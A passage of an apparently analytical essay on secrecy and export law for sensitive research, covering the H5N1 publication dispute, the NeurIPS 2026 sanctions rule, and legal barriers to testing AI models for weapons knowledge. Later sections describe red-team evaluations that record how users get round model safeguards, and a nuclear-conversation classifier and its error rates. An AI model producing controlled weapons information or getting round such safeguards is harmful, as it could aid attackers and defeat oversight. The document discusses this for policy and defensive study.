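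Export law made the problem worse. If scientists withhold part of a paper for security reasons, that part can lose the American exemption for fundamental research, and sending it to a foreign colleague may need a licence. CTV News reported that these laws would have made it impossible to share the data from the two papers in redacted form. Full publication and total secrecy were therefore both legal, but the compromise that the board and the editors wanted was not workable.

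In February 2012 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts and now supported publishing both, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The revisions gave more information about how the viruses spread, and the danger looked smaller than it had in December. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's mutant virus through the air had died. The board also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in nature. The dissenting members replied that surveillance was too poor to catch such a virus in time.

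It is hard to say how much the new evidence mattered compared with the failure to find a way to share the details. Berns said the failure was the real reason, and another member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to keep the redactions. If they were right, the board gave up a restriction it still thought sensible because it had no way to carry it out. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the dispute had delayed both by some months.

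### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also had to satisfy the Dutch government. European Union rules list highly pathogenic H5 viruses as dual-use items and also cover the technology for producing them. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that in March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed an export licence. It was the first time any European government had required one for a manuscript. A presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, describes the licence as the only instrument that seemed available to officials.

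Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence, then applied under protest because he otherwise risked up to six years in prison. The government granted the licence on 27 April. In a letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the responsible state secretary, Bleker, mentioned the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The ministry said it had also weighed academic freedom, health and safety. Enemark thinks the decision must have rested on experts' subjective judgements, because nobody had the data to measure either the risk of terrorism or the benefit to public health.

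The licence requirement depended on geography, not on Fouchier's nationality. Kawaoka had done similar work in Wisconsin and could publish it without an American licence. Formally, Fouchier might not have needed a licence if he had chosen a journal within the EU, although people outside the EU could have read the paper online within minutes.

Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. Fouchier's lawyer argued that the EU rules exempted the paper because its methods were already in the public domain and because the work was basic scientific research. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It pointed out that Fouchier had identified new genetic changes, and took the interest from *Science* as a sign that the findings were novel, which counted against the public-domain argument. The judges also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that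 researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no injury. The court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence at all. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, explained in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that a scientist who objects must therefore go to court before applying, which could delay a paper for years. That October the government told parliament that it still expected researchers to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*).

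Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export" to give governments an option between censorship and full publication. A paper's author would name the scientists who need the findings, and the government would license transfers to them. A journal could supply a letter assuring recipients that its reviewers had found the work sound. The government would also send the findings and the list of recipients to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion of a secret weapons programme. This addresses a real diplomatic problem, but it would give the dangerous details to well over a hundred governments, any of which might leak them. The author would also lose most of the career benefit of publishing.

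### Would voluntary review suit AI safety papers?

A similar scheme for AI would invite researchers to send sensitive papers to a government body before publication. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government institutes that test AI models, are the obvious candidates.

The best argument for government review before publication is that a reviewer may know something the author cannot. Suppose a team tests whether a model can help make a pathogen more transmissible, and plans to print ten of the model's answers as examples. Nine may repeat textbook material while the tenth fills a gap that has held up real weapons programmes. The team cannot know this, because the information about those programmes is classified. A cleared specialist could ask them to drop that example and publish the rest. The cryptography trial suggests that such requests could be rare and that authors would often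 accept them. The trial also left researchers free to publish, which makes it much milder than classification.

However, the cryptography scheme depended on conditions that AI research mostly lacks. Wallerstein lists them: a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, fewer than 100 papers a year, an agency that used the science itself, and very few problem papers. AI conferences now receive tens of thousands of submissions a year from all over the world, and many authors post their work online before any journal or conference has accepted it. A laboratory in Beijing has little reason to show an American agency its results early. If it publishes a method that an American team held back a month before, the American team will have gained nothing by waiting.

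This objection rules out reviewing AI safety papers in general, because most of them describe general methods and a reviewer would rarely find anything to remove. The objection is much weaker for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, where there are fewer papers and governments employ people who know the subject. A small review scheme for those papers seems worth trying. It would need a short deadline, written reasons and an appeal to people outside the agency, all of which the 1981 proposal at least attempted. The appeal matters because a security agency may have its own interests. The NSA benefited when foreign codes stayed weak, and an agency that wants to exploit a flaw in a rival's AI model might likewise prefer that nobody publish it.

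Governments would also have to decide in advance how other researchers, including foreign ones, could lawfully see whatever an author agreed to leave out. The NSABB looked for a way to do this only after it had advised redaction, when two journals were already waiting to publish.

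## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The restriction applied regardless of what a paper said, unlike the earlier disputes with cryptographers in the 1970s and virologists in 2011, when officials were worried about the contents of particular papers.

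The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most prestigious AI conferences, and researchers often value a paper there as highly as other scientists value one in a top journal. It publishes many AI safety papers. A non-profit foundation in California runs the conference, so US law applies even though the main 2026 meeting is in Sydney in December.

### From the handbook to the apology

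The foundation published its handbook for authors on Monday 23 March. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The organisers reasoned that they could not accept or publish papers from sanctioned institutions, because sanctions law forbids American organisations to provide "services" to those institutions, and peer review, editing and publishing are services. The handbook linked to a search tool for the US Treasury's sanctions lists.

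The China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by urging Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and not to submit papers to it (Zhan, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). If the organisers did not correct the rule promptly, CCF would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals, which Chinese universities often consult when they hire and promote people.

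On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would take NeurIPS off its own list, according to Global Times, a state-run daily. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as translated in Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Some of the protest came from outside China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not review any NeurIPS papers in 2026.

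CAST added penalties on Friday 27 March in its *Statement* (2026). It stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stopped recognising papers accepted there as "representative achievements", the selected works that applicants for CAST projects submit as evidence of their ability.

NeurIPS apologised on X soon afterwards, according to Baptista of Reuters. In a notice also posted on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, the organisers explained that they had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than they had to follow. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, accepted responsibility, and changed the link and the text.

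The earlier boycott calls and the complaints of researchers elsewhere probably did more than CAST's statement to hurry the organisers into a correction. The apology came within hours of that statement, but NeurIPS had already posted a vaguer response on X the day before, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis.

### Which institutions the rule covered

News reports disagreed about who could no longer submit. An AFP report published in The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), listed Huawei, the drone maker DJI, the chipmaker SMIC, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among the Chinese bodies under US sanctions. Tang and Global Times wrote that the rule covered a single Treasury list that included about 873 Chinese entities. Others referred to the Entity List, which belongs to a different department. The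 three relevant US lists have very different effects.

| List | Who keeps it | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | Freezes assets in the US and bars Americans from almost all dealings, including services | Skoltech, a technology university in Moscow |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | OFAC | Bars Americans from trading the companies' securities | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime |
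| Entity List | Commerce Department | Requires a licence to send listed organisations goods, software or technology under the Export Administration Regulations | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University |

Global Times quotes the original handbook as naming only SDNs. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* quotes an earlier text that refers to "sanctioned institutions" and names no list, which fits the accounts in Caixin and The Star. NeurIPS wrote that it had "clarified the text" and replaced the link. The most likely explanation is that Global Times, which published after the apology, copied the corrected version.

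If so, authors had to rely on the link to find out which institutions counted as sanctioned, and it opened a search of all OFAC's lists. Huawei and SMIC would have come up because they are on the securities list, although that list bans buying a company's shares, not reviewing its papers. The two universities would not have come up, because the Treasury tool does not search the Entity List. Their researchers still had reason to worry, since the handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions".

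The corrected rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe to represent or be "affiliated with" one. NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions that the government classes as "Non-SDN". Huawei can therefore submit. (The page attributes the list to the State Department, though OFAC is part of the Treasury.)

The SDN list includes banks, manufacturers and several universities, among them Skoltech, which the US added in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The remaining restriction is therefore broader than The Wire China suggests when it describes the list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. If the figure of 873 is right, the narrower rule also covers hundreds of Chinese entities, but neither outlet that published the figure explains how it was counted.

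### What US law requires of a publisher

Most SDN sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. An American organisation needs an OFAC licence to provide a service to anyone on the list. Someone who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to 20 years.

In 1988, Congress barred the President from using these powers to stop Americans from importing or exporting publications, films and other information. Under this informational materials exemption, an American can read a Skoltech paper, and an American publisher can sell a journal in Moscow. However, OFAC applies the exemption to finished works and treats help in producing them separately. Peer review is hard to classify because the author submits a finished manuscript, but the reviewers then ask for new experiments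 and corrections that may make the published paper much better.

OFAC once held that journals needed government permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries. It reversed that ruling in 2004, The Transmitter reports, so the engineering society IEEE could go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba. The decision helps NeurIPS only partly, because it dealt with people living under an embargo, whereas SDNs are listed by name.

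No court has decided whether reviewing an SDN's paper is a prohibited service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The nearest thing to a precedent is a 2024 settlement, *GPE v. OFAC*, in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under conditions that included no payment and no technical assistance. Reviewers' comments might well count as technical assistance. NeurIPS tells authors that reviewing an SDN's work is "strictly prohibited". The law appears less settled than that, though most lawyers would probably give a small non-profit the same advice.

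The Entity List creates much less difficulty, because published research generally falls outside the export rules. A conference can review and publish a paper from Beihang University, which is on the list. Reviewers employed by a listed organisation are a harder case, because they receive other people's manuscripts before they are public.

### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

That case began in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE, which the NSA employee had warned about cryptography papers in 1977, barred Huawei employees from reviewing manuscripts for its journals, though they could still submit their own papers. CCF protested, as it would in 2026, and IEEE lifted the restriction within days.

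The AFP report attributes the reversal to opposition from Chinese academics. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* instead credits the Commerce Department, which clarified that its rules did not prevent Huawei staff from taking part in peer review. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the protests gave IEEE a reason to ask the department quickly, and only the department could remove the legal doubt.

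NeurIPS reversed itself just as fast in 2026, but on weaker legal ground, because OFAC issued no statement comparable to the Commerce Department's. The foundation reread its obligations and decided they were narrower than it had first told authors. It could change its mind again if OFAC became stricter or if new lawyers gave different advice. A Huawei researcher planning next year's paper has clearer guidance than in late March, but no official assurance.

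### What CAST kept in force

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. udn's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* summarises a clarification that CAST issued some days later. CAST would still not fund anyone to attend NeurIPS 2026, and projects that had budgeted for the trip would have to spend the money on another international conference or on domestic work. Scholars who paid their own way or had other funding could go.

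CAST also stated that submitting and publishing papers is a scholar's legitimate right, that it would not interfere, and that it attached no political or moral meaning to the choice. Its treatment of the papers themselves depends on the year:

- CAST still accepts NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier as representative works without further checks.
- It does not accept 2026 papers automatically. An author can ask the relevant national society to assess one, and CAST will follow the society's conclusion.
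- It has left open how it will treat papers from 2027 onwards.

These rules apply only to CAST's own programmes. Universities and the specialist societies can still make their own. It is unclear whether CCF carried out its threat to delist the conference.

Formally, Chinese researchers lost some travel funding and a useful credential for grant applications, but many seem to have felt more pressure than that. A Chinese scientist who had served NeurIPS as an area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees decisions, told The Wire China in April that many colleagues would not submit for fear of looking "politically incorrect". Others turned down invitations to help run the review process. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

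It is unknown whether many people stayed away. Authors submitted papers in early May and received decisions on 24 September, but no known figures break down the 2026 submissions, reviewers or accepted papers by country. Participation from China did not stop. The organising committee listed by NeurIPS (2026) includes people from Peking University and from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

A full boycott by researchers in China would have removed many of the conference's papers and authors, judging by the 2025 figures. China overtook the United States in papers presented that year, according to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China traced about 10,300 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Of those traced, roughly 4,100 worked in China and 3,500 in the United States. *The NeurIPS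 Sanctions Controversy* attributes only 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers to mainland institutions, which is hard to reconcile with either count unless it covers only the leading universities.

China's share of papers had been growing, so an unchanged share in 2026 could still reflect a partial boycott. Comparing NeurIPS with other large AI conferences that year would be more informative than a count of its papers alone.

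### What the rule would have meant for safety papers

Several institutions involved in the dispute publish work on AI safety. Huawei's AI research arm, Noah's Ark Lab, contributed to a 2024 conference paper on teaching a language model to avoid harmful answers by having it analyse its own mistakes. Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei wrote a widely used survey of "hallucination", the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. A group at Beihang studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

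The first version of the rule would have excluded the Huawei paper. It would probably have excluded the joint paper too, because one co-author at a listed company would have been enough, even though the university is not in the Treasury's search tool. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook*, authors must also declare all their affiliations in their profiles, including part-time consulting, so that the organisers can spot conflicts of interest. Those profiles would also have revealed a professor who spent a day a week at SenseTime.

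It is hard to say how many safety papers this would have removed. *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, an unofficial tally by besthub.dev, counts 114 Huawei papers on all subjects at ICLR 2026, a conference of similar standing. Presumably only a small share were about safety. The corrected rule does not affect Huawei, but it still excludes Skoltech. Researchers there have worked on estimating when a language model's answer is unreliable, which is useful to anyone who deploys one.

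The researchers could still have posted these papers online for American researchers to read and try out, but they would have lost peer review, and other researchers would have lost the benefit of it. Suppose a team at Huawei reports that a new training method halves the rate of harmful answers. A good reviewer would ask whether the model has also begun refusing harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers but is useless. If the team has to run that test before publication, every later reader benefits. Such questions matter even more for safety claims about a company's own unreleased models, because outsiders cannot run the test themselves.

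The boycott also threatened peer review. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 papers in 2025, and over 20,000 volunteers reviewed them. If a large share of the Chinese reviewers had withdrawn, the remaining reviewers would have had more papers each and less time for every paper, including American papers on safety.

### Legal duty and equal access to review

The best defence of the corrected rule is that the foundation has little choice. Its officers cannot ignore sanctions law just because they find it unscientific, and if they did, they would risk prosecution on behalf of a whole community. The law itself can also be defended as policy. Sanctions work by cutting an organisation off, but a sanctioned weapons developer that submits a paper gets free expert advice and, if the paper is accepted, some prestige. An automatic exemption for research would most help organisations with research departments,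 including those a government most wants to isolate.

Critics answer that excluding such papers also harms the sanctioning country. Accepted papers are public, so American laboratories learn from them too. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the rule as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, accepted that the organisers should not break the law but wanted to know whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption, a fair question that the apology does not answer.

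In *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远*, Wang, who chairs the supervisory board of the Chinese Association of Automation, argues more broadly that the United States uses conferences it hosts to extend its sanctions to other countries' science. He also alleges that in 2025 NeurIPS accepted papers by Russian scholars and then refused them because of the scholars' institutions. If this is true, it supports the organisers' claim that the narrow rule was existing practice, and it means that the practice drew little attention until it seemed to affect Huawei.

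Moving the foundation out of the United States, as some researchers want, would help less than they hope, because US sanctions bind American citizens wherever they live. A foundation in Zurich could accept a paper from Skoltech but might have to keep it away from American reviewers. US–Chinese co-authorship in AI is already falling, and a conference that assigned papers by reviewers' citizenship could deepen the split it was trying to avoid.

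NeurIPS cannot defend the original rule as a legal duty, because no law required it to refuse papers from Huawei. A similar mistake could easily happen again. Organisers risk prosecution for reviewing one forbidden paper but only complaints for turning away a hundred permitted ones, so lawyers advise caution. In March 2026 the complaints came from a country that supplies a large part of the conference's papers, and researchers from a smaller country might have waited much longer for an apology. More protest would do less to prevent a repeat than written guidance from OFAC on whether peer review is a service and whether a listed institution's employee may submit independently.

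Exclusion under the sanctions rule differs from bias among reviewers. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) forbids judging a paper on anything other than scientific and academic merit, and the conference hides authors' names from reviewers. A reviewer who distrusts Chinese laboratories may still guess where a paper comes from, but blind review makes it harder to act on that prejudice. It does not protect a paper that the organisers reject because of the author's employer, since they must check the affiliation to apply the rule and no reviewer sees the paper.

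In Merton's terms, the sanctions rule restricts who can participate but does not change the criteria for judging research. NeurIPS never claimed that Huawei's results were less likely to be true, so the rule is less insulting than bias. It is also easier to challenge, because anyone can read it, whereas bias has to be inferred from patterns across many decisions. But the rule is harsher on excluded authors, who could still persuade a biased reviewer with strong evidence.

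CAST's response has a related flaw. It maintains that science should be open and free of politics, yet two equally good papers by the same author now count differently in its grant competitions if NeurIPS accepted one in 2025 and the other in 2026. Allowing a national society to assess the paper softens this considerably, since the society is supposed to judge the work itself. But the author has to apply for that assessment because of a dispute unrelated to the paper.

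## Testing AI models for weapons knowledge under export and secrecy law

Most work by NeurIPS authors falls outside US export controls because they intend to publish it. Companies that test AI models for weapons knowledge usually keep the details confidential, for good reason, and so lose that protection. Under export law, an employee's nationality can then determine whether they may read their own company's test results.

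Testing AI models for weapons knowledge has become more important as the models have improved. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their leading models often outperformed human experts in biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons now make it harder to find out how dangerous the models' knowledge of biology is.

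### What an evaluation produces

A typical evaluation team combines specialists in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons with red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They test the model's knowledge with short questions, hold long conversations with it, and set it multi-step tasks, which sometimes use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. They record how easily a user can get round the safeguards and judge whether the model would make an attacker more capable. If the results are worrying, engineers use them to improve the safeguards. Companies also hire outside evaluators such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, or work with UK AISI.

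The work leaves behind several documents, some more sensitive than others:

- Prompts are often harmless, but an expert's question can give away a method by describing most of it.
- Transcripts contain the model's answers, including any that the safeguards should have blocked.
- Marking notes record which answers an expert thought correct. They can be more sensitive than the transcript, because they help a reader who could not have told a good answer from a bad one.
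- Reports may quote all of these. A report that gives only scores probably contains nothing controlled.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what it helps someone do, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. A model's answers may be controlled even if the company trained it on public data, because the model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and an answer to one user is not a publication.

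Lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, a US policy organisation, worked with an expert who used to classify items under the ITAR to test publicly available models from four leading American developers. They asked the models straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. They have not named the categories, to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

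The EAR exempt published information, so a company might avoid them by posting a transcript on a public website, but it could need a licence to send the same transcript in confidence to one foreign toxicologist. The journals that held the H5N1 papers faced much the same problem in 2012. Publication is the worst option for a transcript that would help someone build a weapon.

### Three readers of one report

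Suppose a company in San Francisco writes a confidential report on a biological evaluation it has finished. One passage gives technical information on producing a toxin controlled under the EAR. Another concerns a pathogen altered for military use, which falls under the ITAR. Three specialists at the company need to read the report: a US citizen, a Canadian and a South African. South Africa is not in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. Neither the Canadian nor the South African is a US permanent resident, so showing either of them the report is a deemed export to that person's home country.

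On Bloomfield and colleagues' account of the rules, the company's position would be roughly this:

| Reader | Toxin passage (EAR) | Military pathogen passage (ITAR) | Wait for a first authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence | No authorisation | None |
| Canadian | No licence, if the passage is among the technologies freed for Australia Group members | State Department authorisation | A month or more, for the ITAR passage |
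| South African | Commerce Department licence, unless an exception applies | State Department authorisation | A month or more from each department |

Canada's alliance with the United States does little to help the Canadian, because the ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. The South African might qualify for an EAR exception if she were reading the report for a government agency that works on biodefence with the United States or an allied government, but a company employee normally would not.

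Competition pushes companies to finish evaluations within weeks, so a month is a long time. A company that does not want to delay a release can restrict the work to Americans, cut the passages or risk breaking the law. Cutting the military passage would let the Canadian read the rest immediately, but she could not check the expert's judgement on the part most likely to matter.

Both departments can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a company that plans ahead may wait only once for each foreign specialist. Planning ahead helps less when an evaluator finds something unexpected and needs advice from someone new, or when the authorisation does not cover the information the model has produced.

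US citizens have a different worry, because the EAR forbid them, anywhere in the world, to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Read literally, that might cover an American who persuades a model to describe a step towards a weapon in order to fix the flaw that let it answer. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not cover such work, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not confirmed this when they wrote. Because the penalty could be prison, a researcher may reasonably hesitate to run these tests.

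It is unclear how much the rules have harmed testing, because no public figures show how many evaluations have started late or gone ahead without a foreign specialist. Many of the foreign experts that Bloomfield and colleagues have in mind come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, which all belong to the Australia Group, so the EAR may often let them read biological material without a licence. The ITAR are stricter but cover only agents designed or modified for military purposes. The legal argument is still convincing, because a company can lose its best reviewer for reasons unrelated to competence. A recent paper in *Science* by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders that an American-only team might have missed, and helped to fix them.

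### When a model writes nuclear secrets

Nuclear evaluations also come under the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. The government objected to this kind of combination of public facts in the *Progressive* case.

The company's good intentions might not protect it. Judge Warren did not look closely at what the magazine's staff had intended. Once he accepted that the article could injure the United States, he largely assumed they had reason to believe it would. An AI company that has publicly warned about its own models' nuclear risks would find it even harder to claim it was unaware of the danger.

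Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can filter what a closed model tells users, so perhaps only certain outputs would be secret. With an open-weight model, the weights might be born secret if users can extract weapons information from them, and the company cannot recall copies already downloaded. This analysis relies heavily on one preliminary injunction that the appeals court never reviewed. A judge today might read the law more narrowly, particularly for weights that contain no readable text.

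The Department of Energy's rules also make the doctrine less automatic than its name suggests. Under *Title 10* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. So when a private tester in California gets an alarming answer from a model, officials have not yet ruled it secret, but she cannot safely share it because they still might. The provision covers only people in the United States who are not working under a government contract, so it would not help a tester at UK AISI in London.

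Outside testers also have difficulty finding out whether the model was right. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret, because confirmation can do more damage than the original text. If someone posts a model's bomb design online, a cleared physicist cannot tell an outsider whether it would work. The same concern would presumably stop the physicist from assessing a tester's private transcript. The tester can show that the model gave a long, confident answer, but a model can also give such an answer about a device that would never explode, so she needs the government's help to finish the evaluation.

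Large companies can approach officials privately. Zhang and Henderson point out that smaller developers have no such channel, and want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, with a clear procedure for evaluating it. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also subpoena a developer if either suspects that the developer's model is disclosing sensitive nuclear information.

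The Atomic Energy Act may also limit what US states can do. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the nuclear part anyway, because the Act already controls the same information and has no clause preserving state powers over it. That seems plausible for a state rule about which nuclear information a model may disclose. It is less clear that the Act would override state liability after a disaster, since in 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant. The Act does not cover biological or chemical weapons, so the argument does not apply to state rules on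 them.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, found a way to use secret knowledge without disclosing it. They built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

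1. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from NNSA examples, so that it did not have to hand over users' real ones, and ran them through the classifier.
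5. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

The agency's experts could use everything they knew to choose the signs, but did not have to explain the physics behind them. A customs officer can similarly learn which parts to stop at the border without learning how to build a centrifuge.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. In preliminary testing, it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the testing used more than 300 prompts.

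The classifier mislabelled 3.8 percent of all prompts, and every mistake was a harmful prompt that it missed. Since it missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, they must have made up about 73 percent of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the total was a little over 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent would still have about a one in twenty chance of labelling all 80 correctly.

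In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If ten of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous and the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. When Anthropic began monitoring a share of Claude's traffic, it found false alarms, including some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running.

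Outsiders can check the arithmetic but little else. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but its public account omits the NNSA's list and the test prompts, and describes no check by anyone independent of the two partners. The NNSA supplied the signs and judged the labels, so the test measured how well the classifier matches the agency's judgement. The test could not reveal a type of dangerous conversation that the agency had not thought of.

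Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says the promise that Claude will not help someone build a nuclear weapon is security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The cases of Phillips and Morland partly answer her argument, since both men worked out sensitive designs without access to classified documents. Only testing can show whether Claude could do the same, and Anthropic's account of the classifier does not include the findings of the NNSA's red team, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger it blocks is real or hypothetical.

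The partnership also depends on relations between the company and the government. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. It is unclear what happened to the classifier project after that review. Anthropic could presumably keep running the program without the NNSA, but it would struggle to update the list of signs.

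### Exempting the tests but not the releases

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and its State Department counterpart, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), to begin with written guidance, which they could issue without changing the regulations. The guidance would explain how to get multi-year authorisations for evaluation work, set deadlines for deciding applications, and confirm that an American who tests a model in good faith is not assisting a weapons programme.

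The next step would be an exception to the licence requirement under both regimes, so that approved organisations could share evaluation material with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. To prevent abuse, the agencies might limit the exception to nationals of low-risk countries and require staff screening, records for government inspection and regular audits. The Canadian in San Francisco would probably benefit, but the South African might not, depending on which countries the agencies chose.

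OpenAI has asked for something broader. In a letter to the White House science office dated 27 October 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), requested general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work, or confirmation that companies do not need them. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "and other sensitive domains". Lehane wrote that companies would work with "vetted personnel", but did not explain who would vet them or whether nationality would count. Vetting based on each person's record would be closer to universalism than a list of approved countries, but it would also take longer, and OpenAI wants to avoid delays.

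Other requests in the letter would reduce outside scrutiny. OpenAI wanted sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give to CAISI to be exempt from freedom of information requests. It also suggested protecting companies that work with CAISI from state laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Both requests have reasonable arguments behind them, since companies may share more if they know the data will stay private. But a state that could not see the results or regulate the model would have to trust CAISI and the company.

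Export liability can also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to a user in China, the company that runs it is probably the exporter, and it can face civil penalties even if the user tricked the model. A company that takes this risk seriously has a strong reason to check before release whether its model can produce such information. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, and want the agencies to make testing easier while keeping companies responsible for what they release. A broad exemption for "AI safety work" could weaken the incentive to test if companies stretched it to cover ordinary use of the model.

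Companies may not always have an incentive to test their models. Where liability is strict, a company gains by testing, because ignorance is no defence. But criminal liability under the Atomic Energy Act depends on intent or on having reason to believe that disclosure would cause injury, and an internal report on a model's nuclear knowledge could be used as evidence of either. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run the test, or at least not to write down the result. An exemption that allowed the test but left the report usable against the company would not fully solve this problem. Protecting companies that report what they find and fix it before release would probably solve it.

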